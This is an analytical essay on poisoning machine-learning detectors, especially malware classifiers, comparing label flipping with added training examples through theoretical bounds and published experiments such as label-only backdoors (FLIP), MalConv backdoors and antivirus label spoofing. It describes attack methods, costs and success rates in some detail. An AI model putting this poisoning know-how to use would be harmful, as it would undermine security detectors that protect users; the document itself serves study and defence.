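The main obstacle to labelling by hand is the amount of work. At one minute per example, one person would need nearly 20,000 hours, or about 11 working years, to label Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million examples. Three votes per example would take about 33 years. Models are far cheaper. In 2024, Alaofi and colleagues paid $29.49 for GPT-4 to label 4,222 short passages and $2.63 for Llama 3 70B. At those rates, 1.19 million labels would cost about $8,300 with GPT-4 or $740 with Llama 3 70B. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues observed that the growing need for training data forces developers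 to automate and outsource its preparation.

Trusted staff can be inconsistent too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists inconsistency between annotators, cost and slowness among the common problems of large-scale manual labelling. An operator who ignores user reports also loses a free, early warning of new spam.

In-house labelling protects much less against indirect influence. An honest employee can misjudge a malicious program that looks harmless, and the attacker can still influence which examples the employee sees. The attack in *Double-Cross Attacks* depended on correct labels, so its images would have worked just as well if trusted staff had labelled them.

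A cheaper compromise is to have trusted people check only a sample of the labels. Reviewers for SafeAtlas-VL checked 4,500 examples and found 94.3% of them correct, so about 257 were wrong. If an attacker had corrupted one label in a thousand, reviewers checking a random sample of the same size would find only four or five more errors.

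## Why a changed label can do more harm than an added example

The claim that labels are an especially efficient target for poisoning depends on four premises:

1. A changed label moves the detector further, per corrupted example, than an added example does.
2. An attacker needs less knowledge of the detector to change labels.
3. Labellers are within an outsider's reach.
4. Wrong labels are hard to notice.

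The third premise holds for some detectors, since spammers have sent Gmail false reports in bulk. Whether the fourth holds depends on what checks the operator runs. The first is partly arithmetic, so it can be tested on paper without measuring an attack.

An added example may have a correct label or, if the attacker can also influence labelling, a wrong one. How its harm compares with that of a changed label depends heavily on which label it has.

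### Ten neighbours

Suppose a detector classifies a file by a majority vote among all training files within a fixed distance of it. The attacker's program has ten such neighbours, all malicious and correctly labelled, so the vote is 10 to 0 for "malicious".

To outvote ten unanimous neighbours, an attacker must add eleven files labelled "harmless", for a vote of 11 to 10, but needs to change only six of the existing labels, for a vote of 6 to 4. An added file closes the gap by one vote, while a changed label closes it by two because it moves a vote from one side to the other. With m unanimous neighbours, the attacker needs m + 1 additions or ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 changes, and the ratio of additions to changes approaches two as m grows.

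This advantage depends on which neighbours the detector counts. If it always uses the ten nearest files, however far away they are, an added file that is closer than the existing neighbours replaces one of them. Six such additions then produce the same 6 to 4 split as six flipped labels.

The eleven added files also need "harmless" labels. An attacker who can add training files but can't control their labels has to find or build eleven truly harmless files that resemble the malware this closely, and there may not be any.

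### The pull of one example

Many detectors learn by small corrections instead of voting. Logistic regression is the simplest. It gives each feature a weight, and turns the weighted sum w·x into a probability that the file is malicious, σ = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). (Here x stands for the file's list of features.) Training adjusts w to reduce the loss −y ln σ − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ), whose gradient for one example is

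(σ − y)x.

Each training step moves w slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, so the factor σ − y determines how far an example moves w and in which direction.

If the detector already scores a malicious file at 0.99, the correct label, y = 1, gives a factor (score minus label) of −0.01, and the file has almost no effect on the weights. The wrong label, y = 0, gives a factor of 0.99, so the file shifts the weights 99 times as much, towards classifying it as harmless.

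This ratio compares a wrong label with a right one, so it is of little use for comparing flips with additions. Flipping the file's label changes the factor from −0.01 to 0.99, a difference of 1. Adding a second copy of the file with the wrong label contributes 0.99, which is nearly as much. The flip gains only an extra 0.01, because it also removes the correct example's contribution. For a file scored at 0.5, a flip still changes the factor by 1 but a wrongly labelled copy contributes only 0.5, so the flip has twice the effect, as it did in the vote.

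A correctly labelled example can change the detector as much as a mislabelled one if the detector is wrong about it. A harmless file scored at 0.99 has a factor of 0.99 when its label is correct. This helps explain why Kirci and Gursoy's backdoors worked better in texts that a substitute model misjudged. The gradient is also proportional to x, so an attacker who controls the input may be able to increase its effect by choosing larger feature values, which an attacker who only changes labels cannot do.

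A wrong label that pulls strongly on the score at first can still have little final effect. Suppose 100 malicious files have identical features, and one of them has the wrong label. At σ = 0.99, the 99 correct labels contribute 99 × (−0.01) and the wrong one contributes 0.99, which sums to zero. If no other files affect the score, it settles at 0.99, the share of the 100 labelled "malicious". To get the score below 0.5, the attacker must flip more than half of the labels, as with the majority vote. A single wrong label is therefore most dangerous when few correctly labelled files have similar features.

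### Worst cases for a corrupted fraction

Learning theorists have worked out how much damage an attacker can do by corrupting a fraction η of the training data. They usually assume that the detector's rule comes from a known set, and that one rule in the set classifies every input correctly. The detector's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new input from the same source as the honest data. Without an attack, enough honest data can bring this error as close to zero as the operator likes, so any error that remains is due to the attacker. The bounds below are for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same input the same class.

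Leslie Valiant introduced the oldest model, malicious noise, in 1985. The attacker controls each training example with probability η and can give it any input and any label. Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) under this model.

This model fits additions well, because the attacker's places are random and the honest examples remain a random sample. If an attacker adds m examples to N honest ones, then η = m/(N + m), and η/(1 − η) = m/N. The added examples may have wrong labels.

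In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) considered a more powerful attacker, who sees the whole honest sample, chooses which examples to remove, and replaces them with anything. The best achievable error rises to 2η, even if the attacker can only flip the labels of the chosen examples.

The proof for flips uses two rules that agree everywhere except on one input, x*, which makes up 2η of all the data. Whichever rule is true, the attacker flips each label on x* with probability one half. This uses up the budget of η exactly, since half of 2η is η. The labels on x* now look like coin tosses under either rule, and nothing else has changed, so the training set contains no evidence about which rule is true. A deterministic detector has to put x* in one class, and that class is wrong under one of the two rules, which gives an error of 2η.

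A similar construction gives the bound for malicious noise. Let x* make up η/(1 − η) of the honest data. Honest examples fill 1 − η of the training set, so correctly labelled copies of x* make up η of it. The attacker fills the other places with copies of x* that have the opposite label, which also make up η, and the labels are again evenly split. (Kearns and Li's own proof uses four inputs and separate sources of positive and negative examples, but works on the same principle.)

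Suppose an attacker corrupts a fraction η of the training data, and the detector picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. The true rule disagrees with at most η of the labels, so the chosen rule does too. If the attacker only flips labels, the two rules can differ on at most 2η of the inputs. Under malicious noise, all of the chosen rule's disagreements could at worst fall on the honest examples, which make up 1 − η of the data, so its error on them is at most η/(1 − η).

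If an operator has 100,000 honest examples, an attacker can force an error of 10% by flipping 5,000 well-chosen labels, but only 5% by adding 5,000 wrongly labelled examples. In the worst case, then, a changed label does exactly twice as much harm as an added example, as in the vote.

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same factor of two for a broad family of algorithms whose output stays the same when someone adds an input twice with opposite labels. Replacing one example affects such a learner as much as adding two, because the attacker could add one example to cancel the original and another to serve as the replacement. They showed that if an efficient learner of this kind withstands malicious noise at rate η, it can be converted into one that withstands chosen replacements at a rate just under η/2. Under a standard cryptographic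 assumption, no general conversion does better.

### Detectors that toss a coin

In the two-rule proof, a detector that classifies x* at random is wrong on x* only half the time, so its expected error is η instead of 2η, whichever rule is true. Blanc (2026) worked out how much randomness helps in general in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, and settled several questions that had been open for decades. The table gives the best achievable errors, with the values for η = 5% in brackets.

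| What the attacker may do | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fill randomly chosen places with anything | η/(1 − η) (5.26%) | ½·η/(1 − η) (2.63%) |
| Choose and replace examples; the learner doesn't know the input distribution | 2η (10%) | 3η/2 (7.5%) |
| Choose and replace examples; the learner knows the input distribution | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |
| Choose examples and flip their labels | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |

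When the classifier is randomised, flipping labels still does roughly twice as much damage as adding examples. But it no longer does as much damage as replacing examples, unless the learner is given the correct frequency of each input.

Blanc's lower bound of 3η/2 shows where the extra damage comes from. Suppose two inputs, a and b, each make up about η of the honest data, and the rest consists of very many rare inputs. The attacker removes nearly every copy of a, leaving just enough wrongly labelled copies for a to look like one of the rare inputs. The attacker then fills the freed places with copies of b that have the opposite label, until b's labels are evenly split. The detector misclassifies a, which adds η to its error, and has to guess at b, which adds η/2.

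A learner that knew the true frequencies would detect that *a* had almost disappeared. It can estimate them well enough from a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs. An attacker who only flips labels leaves all the inputs in place, so the learner already has that sample.

### Moving inputs as well as flipping labels

*Learning in the Limit with Adversarial Disturbances* (Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) compares an adversary who can only flip labels with one who can also move the inputs. The detector knows η and may choose at random, but only among rules from the original set. Neither adversary can force an error above 2η, and on some problems even the flip-only adversary forces an error of (1 − η)·2η. At η = 5% these values are 10% and 9.5%, so the two adversaries have nearly the same worst case.

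This differs from Blanc's figure of η for flips because the two results allow the detector different rules. In Caramanis and Mannor's worst case, the inputs are spread evenly over a disc, and each rule marks one wedge, covering η of the area, as positive. The adversary flips every positive label, so a detector restricted to these rules has to guess a wedge. It will probably pick a wrong one, missing the true wedge and marking another by mistake. A detector that could call the whole disc negative would be wrong only on the true wedge, for an error of η. Blanc proves that a learner generally has to go outside the original rules in this way to reach his optima.

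The two adversaries differ even though they share a worst case, as Caramanis and Mannor show with a simple threshold. Inputs are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and those above a cut-off of either 0 or 1 are labelled positive. The two cut-offs give different labels to the inputs between 0 and 1, which are 10% of the total. The true cut-off is 0, and the adversary can corrupt 10% of the data.

If the detector is designed for an adversary who can only flip labels, it can rely on the disputed stretch really holding 10% of the inputs. It has no way to determine which cut-off is right, so it picks each with probability one half, and its expected error is 5%.

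Now suppose that the adversary could also have moved inputs. The best attack is still to flip every label between 0 and 1 without moving anything, but the detector can no longer determine from the data that the stretch originally held 10% of inputs. If the true cut-off is 1, the adversary may have moved inputs out of the stretch, which could have held up to 20%. If the true cut-off is 0, all the labels there are wrong and the adversary has no budget left, so the stretch holds at most 10%. To guard against the larger loss, the detector picks the cut-off of 1 with probability two thirds. Under this attack the true cut-off is 0, so the expected error is two thirds of 10%, or about 6.7%.

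The adversary only flips labels in both cases, so the additional error comes entirely from the detector having to allow for moved inputs. If the adversary can corrupt less than 5% of the data, neither version causes any error, because most labels in the disputed stretch stay correct.

### Additions with correct labels

All the additions so far could carry wrong labels. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, studied an attacker with training influence alone. The attacker sees n honest examples and adds as many inputs as they like, but every label is correct. If the detector picks any rule that fits all its training data, its expected error is at most a constant times

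(d/n) ln(n/d),

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of rules is. (It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.) This bound goes to zero as n grows, however many examples the attacker adds. The attacker can't make the true rule look bad, because it still fits everything.

This supports the premise much more strongly than a factor of two does. Wrong labels on a fixed share of the data can cause an error that remains however much honest data is added, whereas correct labels cause no such lasting error in this setting.

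Correct additions can still harm some algorithms. Larsen and colleagues forced an error of 1/4 on a method close to optimal for ordinary data, using only as many correct additions as there were honest examples. Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports a later result by Mehrotra that, for the hardest sets of rules, no learner can avoid the logarithmic factor. Johny also shows that correct additions do not harm some learners. For example, suppose a detector marks a score as malicious only if it lies between the lowest and highest known malicious scores, and the truth is also such a range. Correct additions can only widen the detector's range towards the true one, never past it.

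These results assume that one of the available rules classifies everything correctly, which is often untrue of real detectors. In the toy detector, the attacker added two harmless files that scored 8, but a malicious file also scored 8, so no rule based on the score can classify all three correctly. The feature extractor has discarded whatever distinguishes them, so the training procedure treats a correctly labelled harmless file much as it would a mislabelled malicious one. The spammer's harmless message about watches works in the same way.

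The results also concern average error, which may not matter to the attacker. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) instead studied what share of test inputs an attacker could get misclassified by adding correctly labelled examples chosen for each input. This share can be large even for learners whose average error is optimal, including the support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes with a straight boundary. Average error also barely reflects backdoors, because inputs containing the trigger hardly ever occur in honest data.

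An attacker who can also alter inputs after training may need to poison very little of the training data, and may not need any wrong labels. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) describes problems in which the attacker only removes a tiny fraction of the training examples, and evasion then succeeds on almost every input.

### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Wrong labels do far less harm when nobody chooses where they go. Suppose an input is malicious with probability p, and a careless labeller gets each label wrong with probability r. The chance that the label reads "malicious" is p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which rearranges to

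p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

As long as r is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, so the best classification of every input stays the same. The labelling mistakes move p′ closer to one half, so the detector needs more data to learn that classification, but it can still learn it with enough data.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version in *Label Noise*. With two classes, r can vary from input to input, as long as at each input it is below one half and the same for both classes. In simulations with logistic regression, accuracy stayed close to the best possible until about half the labels were wrong, then collapsed.

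They also tested the effect of human mistakes, using a ten-class set of photographs in which 40% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier, using features from a network trained without these labels, still classified 95.71% of test images correctly. When they trained a whole neural network on images with randomly flipped labels, its accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels grew, because large networks can memorise mistakes. Resistance to random errors therefore depends on the model as well as on the labels.

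If ten neighbours vote and 5% of all labels are wrong at random, the chance that at least six of the ten are wrong is about three in a million. An attacker who knows which six to change succeeds every time, because the wrong labels are concentrated where they decide the vote. A budget of 5% is harmless when spread evenly, but it can make half the labels wrong in a region that holds 10% of the data, which gives the bound of 2η.

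This weakens the second premise, that label attacks need little knowledge. The attacker may not have to know the learning algorithm, but does have to know which training examples the detector will treat as similar to the target, and that requires some idea of the features.

### Heavy inputs, prices and empty regions

The bound of 2η for deterministic classifiers also depends on an unusual data set. At η = 5%, a single input has to make up 10% of the data. Blanc points out that a learner could memorise the labels of such inputs, and proves that without them a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomised one. The best error against flips then falls from 2η to about η. Additions become less harmful by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

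Malware data sets may contain few inputs that make up such a large share of the data. Joyce and colleagues, for example, skipped near-duplicates when they collected EMBER2024. An operator who did find one file making up a tenth of the training data could also have an analyst examine it once to determine its class.

A count of corrupted examples leaves out the effort each one takes. In the vote, six flips take less effort than eleven additions only if a flip takes less than 11/6, or about 1.8, times as much effort as an addition. Uploading a harmless file to VirusTotal takes almost no effort. Getting a wrong label under EMBER2024's rule requires making at least five unrelated antivirus engines flag a harmless file, or keeping every engine from flagging a malicious one. An annotator, however, can enter a wrong label as easily as a right one.

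An outsider who spoofs labels may not get the full effect of a flip, which removes a correctly labelled example and adds a wrongly labelled one. If the attacker uploads an altered copy of an app and the original is also in the training set with its correct label, the copy offsets the original's effect on training but doesn't remove it. The attacker gets both effects only if the altered copy replaces the original.

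Label flipping also works only on examples already in the training set. Kearns and Li note that a malicious adversary can supply inputs that would never occur in honest data, while labelling errors affect only inputs that do. This difference has little effect on average error, because new inputs rarely fall where the honest data has none, but it matters a great deal to an attacker who can send the finished detector any input. If a program has no neighbours in the training set, a single file added nearby decides the vote.

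## Experiments that compare label attacks with other poisoning

In the worst cases that theorists have analysed, changing a label does twice as much harm as adding a wrongly labelled example. Experiments can show whether attackers get a similar advantage on real data, and how much knowledge and computation they need. Hardly any studies compare flipped labels with added examples directly, so most of the evidence comes from separate attacks on different systems.

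### Flipping labels to reduce accuracy

The simplest label attack is meant to make a detector useless. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, worked out which labels an attacker should flip to do this. They attacked two kinds of support vector machine, one that separates the classes with a straight boundary and one whose boundary can curve.

Xiao and colleagues tried to check every way of flipping 20 of 300 labels but gave up after a month. Their method, ALFA, looks for a set of labels that the original detector fits badly but a retrained detector fits well, which means that retraining has moved the boundary a long way. ALFA took about three seconds on 300 examples.

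The experiments compared ALFA with three simpler strategies on ten data sets and measured the share of labels the attacker had to flip before the detector did no better than guessing. The table shows the average results for training sets of 200 examples.

| Which labels the attacker flips | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Those chosen by ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |
| Those furthest from the boundary | 27.5% | 17.2% |
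| Random ones | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Those nearest the boundary | 70.8% | 62.9% |

Choosing which labels to flip clearly helps the attacker. ALFA needed about two fifths as many flips as random choice against the curved boundary. Against the straight boundary, however, it did no better on average than flipping the labels of the most clear-cut examples, which an annotator can do without any optimisation.

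As noted earlier, a dishonest annotator can most easily win a majority vote on borderline examples. Wrong labels on those examples did the least damage here (last row), so voting may protect a detector's overall accuracy better than the number of wrong labels suggests.

All of these attacks would require changing many labels in a large training set. ALFA's 11% would be about 290,000 labels in EMBER2024's training set, and the share may be higher for a set that large, since the average against the curved boundary rose from 8% with 100 training examples to 12.6% with 300. The guessing standard is also crude. On one data set of 100 examples, randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels was enough to meet it, so that detector was probably poor to begin with.

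Xiao and colleagues gave their attacker the whole training set and the learning method. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) tested an attacker who knew nothing about the model. They trained eight kinds of detector on features of 216,352 Windows files, then flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels at random.

| Detector | Accuracy with clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
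|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Perceptron | 75.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 73.0% | 72.4% | 62.7% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| Decision tree | 59.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% |

This is weak evidence that random flips are dangerous. About 65% of the files were malware, so a program that called everything malware would probably have been more accurate than the unpoisoned decision tree. The multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, became more accurate with 10% of its labels wrong, and two other detectors did better with 20% wrong than with 10%. These erratic changes suggest that something besides the flips affected the results.

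The results are hard to interpret even for the detectors that started out accurate. If the flips had left the logistic regression detector unchanged but 10% of the test labels were wrong, its measured accuracy would be 0.9 × 92.3% + 0.1 × 7.7%, or 83.8%, close to the 83.3% in the table. The same calculation for nearest neighbours gives 87.9%, against 86.6% in the table. Aryal and colleagues write that they kept the test data clean, so the match may be a coincidence. But a nine-point loss from flipping 10% of the training labels is surprising, because logistic regression withstood far more random label noise in the simulations by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues.

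### A backdoor made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. With its method, FLIP, the trigger does not appear in any training image. The attacker needs to influence the labelling during training, and needs inference access afterwards to send images that contain the trigger.

FLIP first trains an ordinary backdoored network, using images that contain the trigger and have the attacker's label. It saves the network's weights, θ, at many points along the way. From a saved point θₖ, it then compares two possible training steps. One uses the poisoned images and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses the clean originals with adjustable labels and leads to φₖ₊₁. FLIP adjusts the labels to minimise

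‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

which is the squared gap between the two destinations, relative to the length of the poisoned step. If the gap were zero at every step, training on clean images with the altered labels would produce exactly the backdoored network. In practice the match is imperfect, but a victim who trains on these labels follows a similar path.

The adjusted labels are lists of probabilities, but an annotator usually has to name one class. FLIP therefore picks the images where the probability of a wrong class most exceeds that of the right one, and relabels them as the wrong class.

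On CIFAR-10, the set of 50,000 small photographs, Jha and colleagues tried to get trucks classified as deer. Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2%, made a ResNet-32 network classify 99.4% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With 500 flips the success rate was 87.2%, and with 150 it was 12.4%.

For comparison, relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen trucks as deer gave a success rate of only 16.2%. Reaching 94.9% took 5,000 flips, which is every truck image in the CIFAR-10 training set. The network then learns to classify all trucks as deer, so the trigger no longer matters.

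Results varied with the data, the network and the trigger. With 1,500 flips, FLIP succeeded 95.2% of the time on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, but only 57% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the larger network VGG-19 reached 69.5%. A trigger that changed only three pixels never exceeded 30% on ResNet-32. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced FLIP's result for one trigger, with a success rate of 99.7%. For another trigger, it reported 32.4% where the original figure was 99.9%, perhaps because its version of that trigger altered fewer pixels.

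### What the label attacker has to know

FLIP's designers also tested attackers with less information. In the table, the attacker flips 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the victim trains a ResNet-32.

| What the attacker lacked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% |
| The method for updating the weights | 97.5% |
| The network's design | 92.9% |
| Both of these | 83.0% |
| 20% of the training images | 96.6% |
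| 40% of the training images | 85.5% |
| 60% of the training images | 62.5% |
| 80% of the training images | 15.7% |

An attacker who guesses the victim's model wrong can still do well, and in one case did better. At 1,500 flips, labels designed on ResNet-32 had a 98.0% success rate against the larger ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% for labels designed on ResNet-18 itself. But the attack transferred poorly to a large pretrained vision transformer whose final layer the victim retrained, where 1,500 flips gave 40.2% success.

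Limited knowledge of the data weakens the attack much more. An attacker who had only a fifth of the images did no better than someone relabelling randomly chosen trucks. This counts against the premise that label attacks need little knowledge. Checkerboard, a clean-label attack that alters photographs, needed no substitute model and no training images except the ones it altered.

Designing the labels takes fairly little computation. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could do it in just under an hour on one graphics processor. They usually trained 50 backdoored networks as guides, but using only one gave nearly the same result, 98.0% with 1,000 flipped labels.

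### Why soft labels are stronger

Some training sets use soft labels, which give a probability for each class instead of naming one. They are common in distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". If someone else supplies the teacher, they control the labels.

Developers have regarded distillation on clean images as a defence against backdoors. Jha and colleagues confirmed that it stops conventional ones. In their test, a conventional backdoor worked 99.9% of the time in the teacher but only 0.2% of the time in the student. The student doesn't learn the backdoor because it affects the teacher's answers only when the trigger is present, and the student's training images never contain the trigger.

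Soft labels let FLIP skip its last step, which rounds the adjusted labels to single classes and discards most of what it has calculated. In logistic regression, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to σ − y, the score minus the label. If y must be 0 or 1, the attacker can choose between only two contributions for each example. Soft labels also allow the values in between, so the attacker can give each example exactly the planned contribution and replace a few large label changes with many small ones.

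In one test on ResNet-18, Jha and colleagues blended the designed labels with the true ones, giving the true labels a weight of 0.8. The backdoor worked 86.1% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. When they rounded the same labels to single classes, the backdoor worked 57.3% of the time. Flipping 1,000 labels on this network produced a success rate of 81.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points.

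The soft-label attack can alter every label in the training set, so its poisoning rate may be 100%. Measuring how far the labels have moved is therefore more useful to an operator than counting corrupted examples. A detector trained on another model's risk scores also learns from soft labels, although FLIP's tests used only photographs.

### Right and wrong labels on the same malware detectors

FLIP shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor through labels, but not whether this takes less effort than doing it through inputs. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023). They attacked MalConv and AvastNet, two neural networks that take a program's raw bytes as input, during an update with about 64,000 new files.

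The first experiments used a simple trigger, a fixed sequence of random bytes. The clean-label attacker added it to harmless programs, while the dirty-label attacker added it to malware and labelled that malware as harmless. Later experiments used a subtler trigger for the clean-label attacker, a combination of values inside the network that many different byte sequences could produce. The table shows the best results against MalConv.

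| Trigger | Labels | What the attacker knew | Share poisoned | Triggered malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bytes | Wrong | Model and training data | 30% | 91% |
| Fixed bytes | Correct | Network design | 30% | 8.5% |
| Internal values | Correct | Design and weights | 0.1% | 100% |
| Internal values | Correct | Design and a fifth of the original data | 3% | 38% |
| Internal values | Correct | Design only | 9% | 32% |

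With the simple trigger, wrong labels made a very large difference. The gap was smaller for AvastNet, at 90% with wrong labels against at most 39.4% with correct ones. A likely reason is that malware labelled as harmless differs from other malware mainly in its trigger, so the network has to use the trigger to fit the label. It can ignore the trigger in a harmless program that is correctly labelled.

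However, the two attackers differed in more than their labels. The dirty-label attacker was an insider who also decided when to stop training, a control that an outside annotator wouldn't have. The most aggressive insider kept training until the backdoor was as strong as possible, and MalConv then caught only 79% of ordinary malware, compared with 96% after a clean update. A more cautious insider, who stopped before ordinary detection suffered, got 79% of triggered malware past MalConv.

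Thirty per cent is also a very high poisoning rate, and the published results don't show how few wrong labels would have been enough. The attack that needed the least poisoned data in the study used correct labels. It succeeded every time with only 0.1% of the update poisoned, when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Much of the apparent advantage of wrong labels therefore came from comparing them with a weak clean-label attack.

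The attacker who used correct labels had another advantage, because some of the poisoned programs were harmless files that the current detector flagged as malware. D'Onghia and colleagues assumed that the company would label these files correctly. As the logistic regression example showed, a correct label has a large effect on a detector that is wrong about the file. With triggers that didn't rely on such files, the attacker needed a slightly higher poisoning rate for a perfect backdoor. The attack weakened more when the attacker had only partial knowledge, and its success rate fell to between 32% and 38%.

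### The same files with different labels

Adding the same files twice, once with correct labels and once with wrong ones, isolates the effect of labels more cleanly. Košťál and Jureček (2026) did this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, using malware they had altered to evade detection.

The experiments began with ordinary evasion. Five programs that modify malware automatically altered two collections of Windows malware to evade a detector trained on the 2018 version of EMBER. Of the files that this detector had originally caught, 98.35% in the first collection and 92.20% in the second got past it after alteration. However, the detector was already weak, having caught only 42.1% of the first collection before any alteration. The newer EMBER2024 detector was much harder to evade. Nobody checked whether the altered files still worked.

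Next they trained a new detector on the first collection, and 26.1% of the altered files evaded it without any poisoning. When they added other altered files labelled harmless, making up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The detector's F₁ score on unaltered files stayed at 0.996, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. When they added altered files with correct labels instead, the evasion rate generally fell below 26.1%.

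Whether these files strengthened or weakened the detector depended only on their labels. Košťál and Jureček added the files as well as the labels, so this is not a label-only attack. The experiment also doesn't compare wrong labels with the best attack that uses correct ones. Correctly labelled malware helps the defender train the detector, so an attacker limited to correct labels would contribute carefully designed harmless programs instead.

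The success rate may also depend on this collection. Its 17 malware families contain many similar files, and the detector trained on them caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second collection. The poisoned files and the test files also came from the same modification programs, which may leave recognisable marks. If so, the detector learned from the wrong labels that those marks are harmless, much as it would in a backdoor attack. On the more varied second collection, 72.9% of altered files evaded the new detector even without poisoning, so wrong labels could not raise the evasion rate as much.

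The experiment also gives context for the 98.35% figure. An attacker facing the old detector does not need poisoning, because altering the files is enough. Wrong labels become useful when the operator has trained a new detector that catches most of the altered files.

### Counting examples on one data set

CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison between attacks that change labels, inputs or both. For dirty-label backdoors, the best figures come from *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026). They studied which images an attacker should alter and relabel when the budget is very small.

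Earlier methods scored images one by one and often picked several that were nearly alike. The new method uses a public image model to sort the candidates into as many groups as there are images to poison, then takes the most typical image from each group. With 20 poisoned images and a small patch as the trigger, this raised the success rate from 81.2% for random selection to 98.3%. With a trigger blended into the whole image, the rate rose from 87.3% to 96.4%. An alternative designed to cover even the most unusual images reached about 51% with the patch, which was worse than random selection.

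The selection took 21 seconds, and the attacker needed the training images but no knowledge of the victim's model. The same 20 images worked against four network designs, with success rates between about 90% and 99%.

The table compares these results with those of the other CIFAR-10 backdoors. The FLIP results are for the version in which the trigger must work on all other classes, as in the other attacks.

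| What the attacker changes | Examples changed | Success rate | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (FLIP) | 1,500 | 95.6% | 2.2 points |
| Images and labels, chosen at random | 20 | 81.2% | 0.1 points |
| Images and labels, chosen for variety | 20 | 98.3% | None |
| Images only (Checkerboard) | 20 | 95.7% | None |

FLIP, which plants this kind of backdoor by changing only labels, needed 75 times as many corrupted examples as the other attacks. This is probably because the training images never contain the trigger, so the attack has to reproduce the trigger's effect through their labels alone.

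Adding wrong labels to altered images improved the attack only slightly. Deliberately chosen images with wrong labels did less than three points better than Checkerboard's correctly labelled images, and randomly chosen ones did worse. The studies used different triggers and not always the same network, so a difference of a few points means little. The factor of 75 is too large for these differences in setup to explain, though a better label-only method could reduce it.

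These counts apply to backdoors. An attacker who wants to ruin a detector's overall accuracy, or to get one particular program accepted, might get more from each flipped label. The experiments on accuracy don't show whether this is so, because they compare label flips only with other label flips.

### The price of a wrong label

A fair test would give each attacker the same goal, data and amount of money, but none of these experiments does that. They give the attacker control of the labels from the start, so they measure the effect of wrong labels but not how much an attacker would have to spend to get them. The formula behind ALFA includes a separate cost for changing each label, but Xiao and colleagues set every cost to one in their experiments.

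The assumption matters a great deal for FLIP. Jha and colleagues have crowdsourcing workers in mind, but their strongest attacker sees all 50,000 images and can flip any label. A real worker sees only the images in their own batch. If three people label each image and the attacker controls a fifth of the accounts, the attacker would see nearly half of the images but, by the formula for majority votes, could decide the label of only about 10%. FLIP did no better than random relabelling when the attacker had 20% of the images to study and relabel. The crowdsourcing attacker could study more images than that but relabel fewer, and no experiment has tested that combination.

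An attacker who has to mislead an honest labeller also risks improving the detector, because the labeller may label some of the added files correctly. Košťál and Jureček measured this risk by varying the share of added files that had wrong labels. In the first collection, the detector improved when only 10% of the labels were wrong, because the correctly labelled files helped it more than the mislabelled ones harmed it. The attack began to work at 20% in that collection, but even 20% wasn't enough in the second.

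Whether an attacker can reach that share depends on the labeller. Most of the ten leading antivirus products in the same study resisted the altered malware fairly well, while some other engines on VirusTotal missed much of it. If malware fools only the weaker engines, a rule that requires one detection would still label it malicious, but a rule that requires detections from half the engines might not.

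## Poisoning malware detectors through antivirus labels

Antivirus engines are the labellers that outsiders can reach most easily, since anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal and read the verdicts.

### How a small change can reverse a label

Label spoofing works because an antivirus engine may flag a file based on a few bytes that match a signature, whereas a learned detector combines evidence from the whole file. A small change can therefore reverse the label and leave the features φ(x) almost the same.

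For example, a detector might record how often each byte value occurs in a program. Changing nine bytes in a million-byte program changes each of these frequencies by at most nine millionths, but an antivirus engine whose signature includes those bytes will no longer find a match. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to change an average of about nine bytes per million in a malicious Windows program to get it past one engine.

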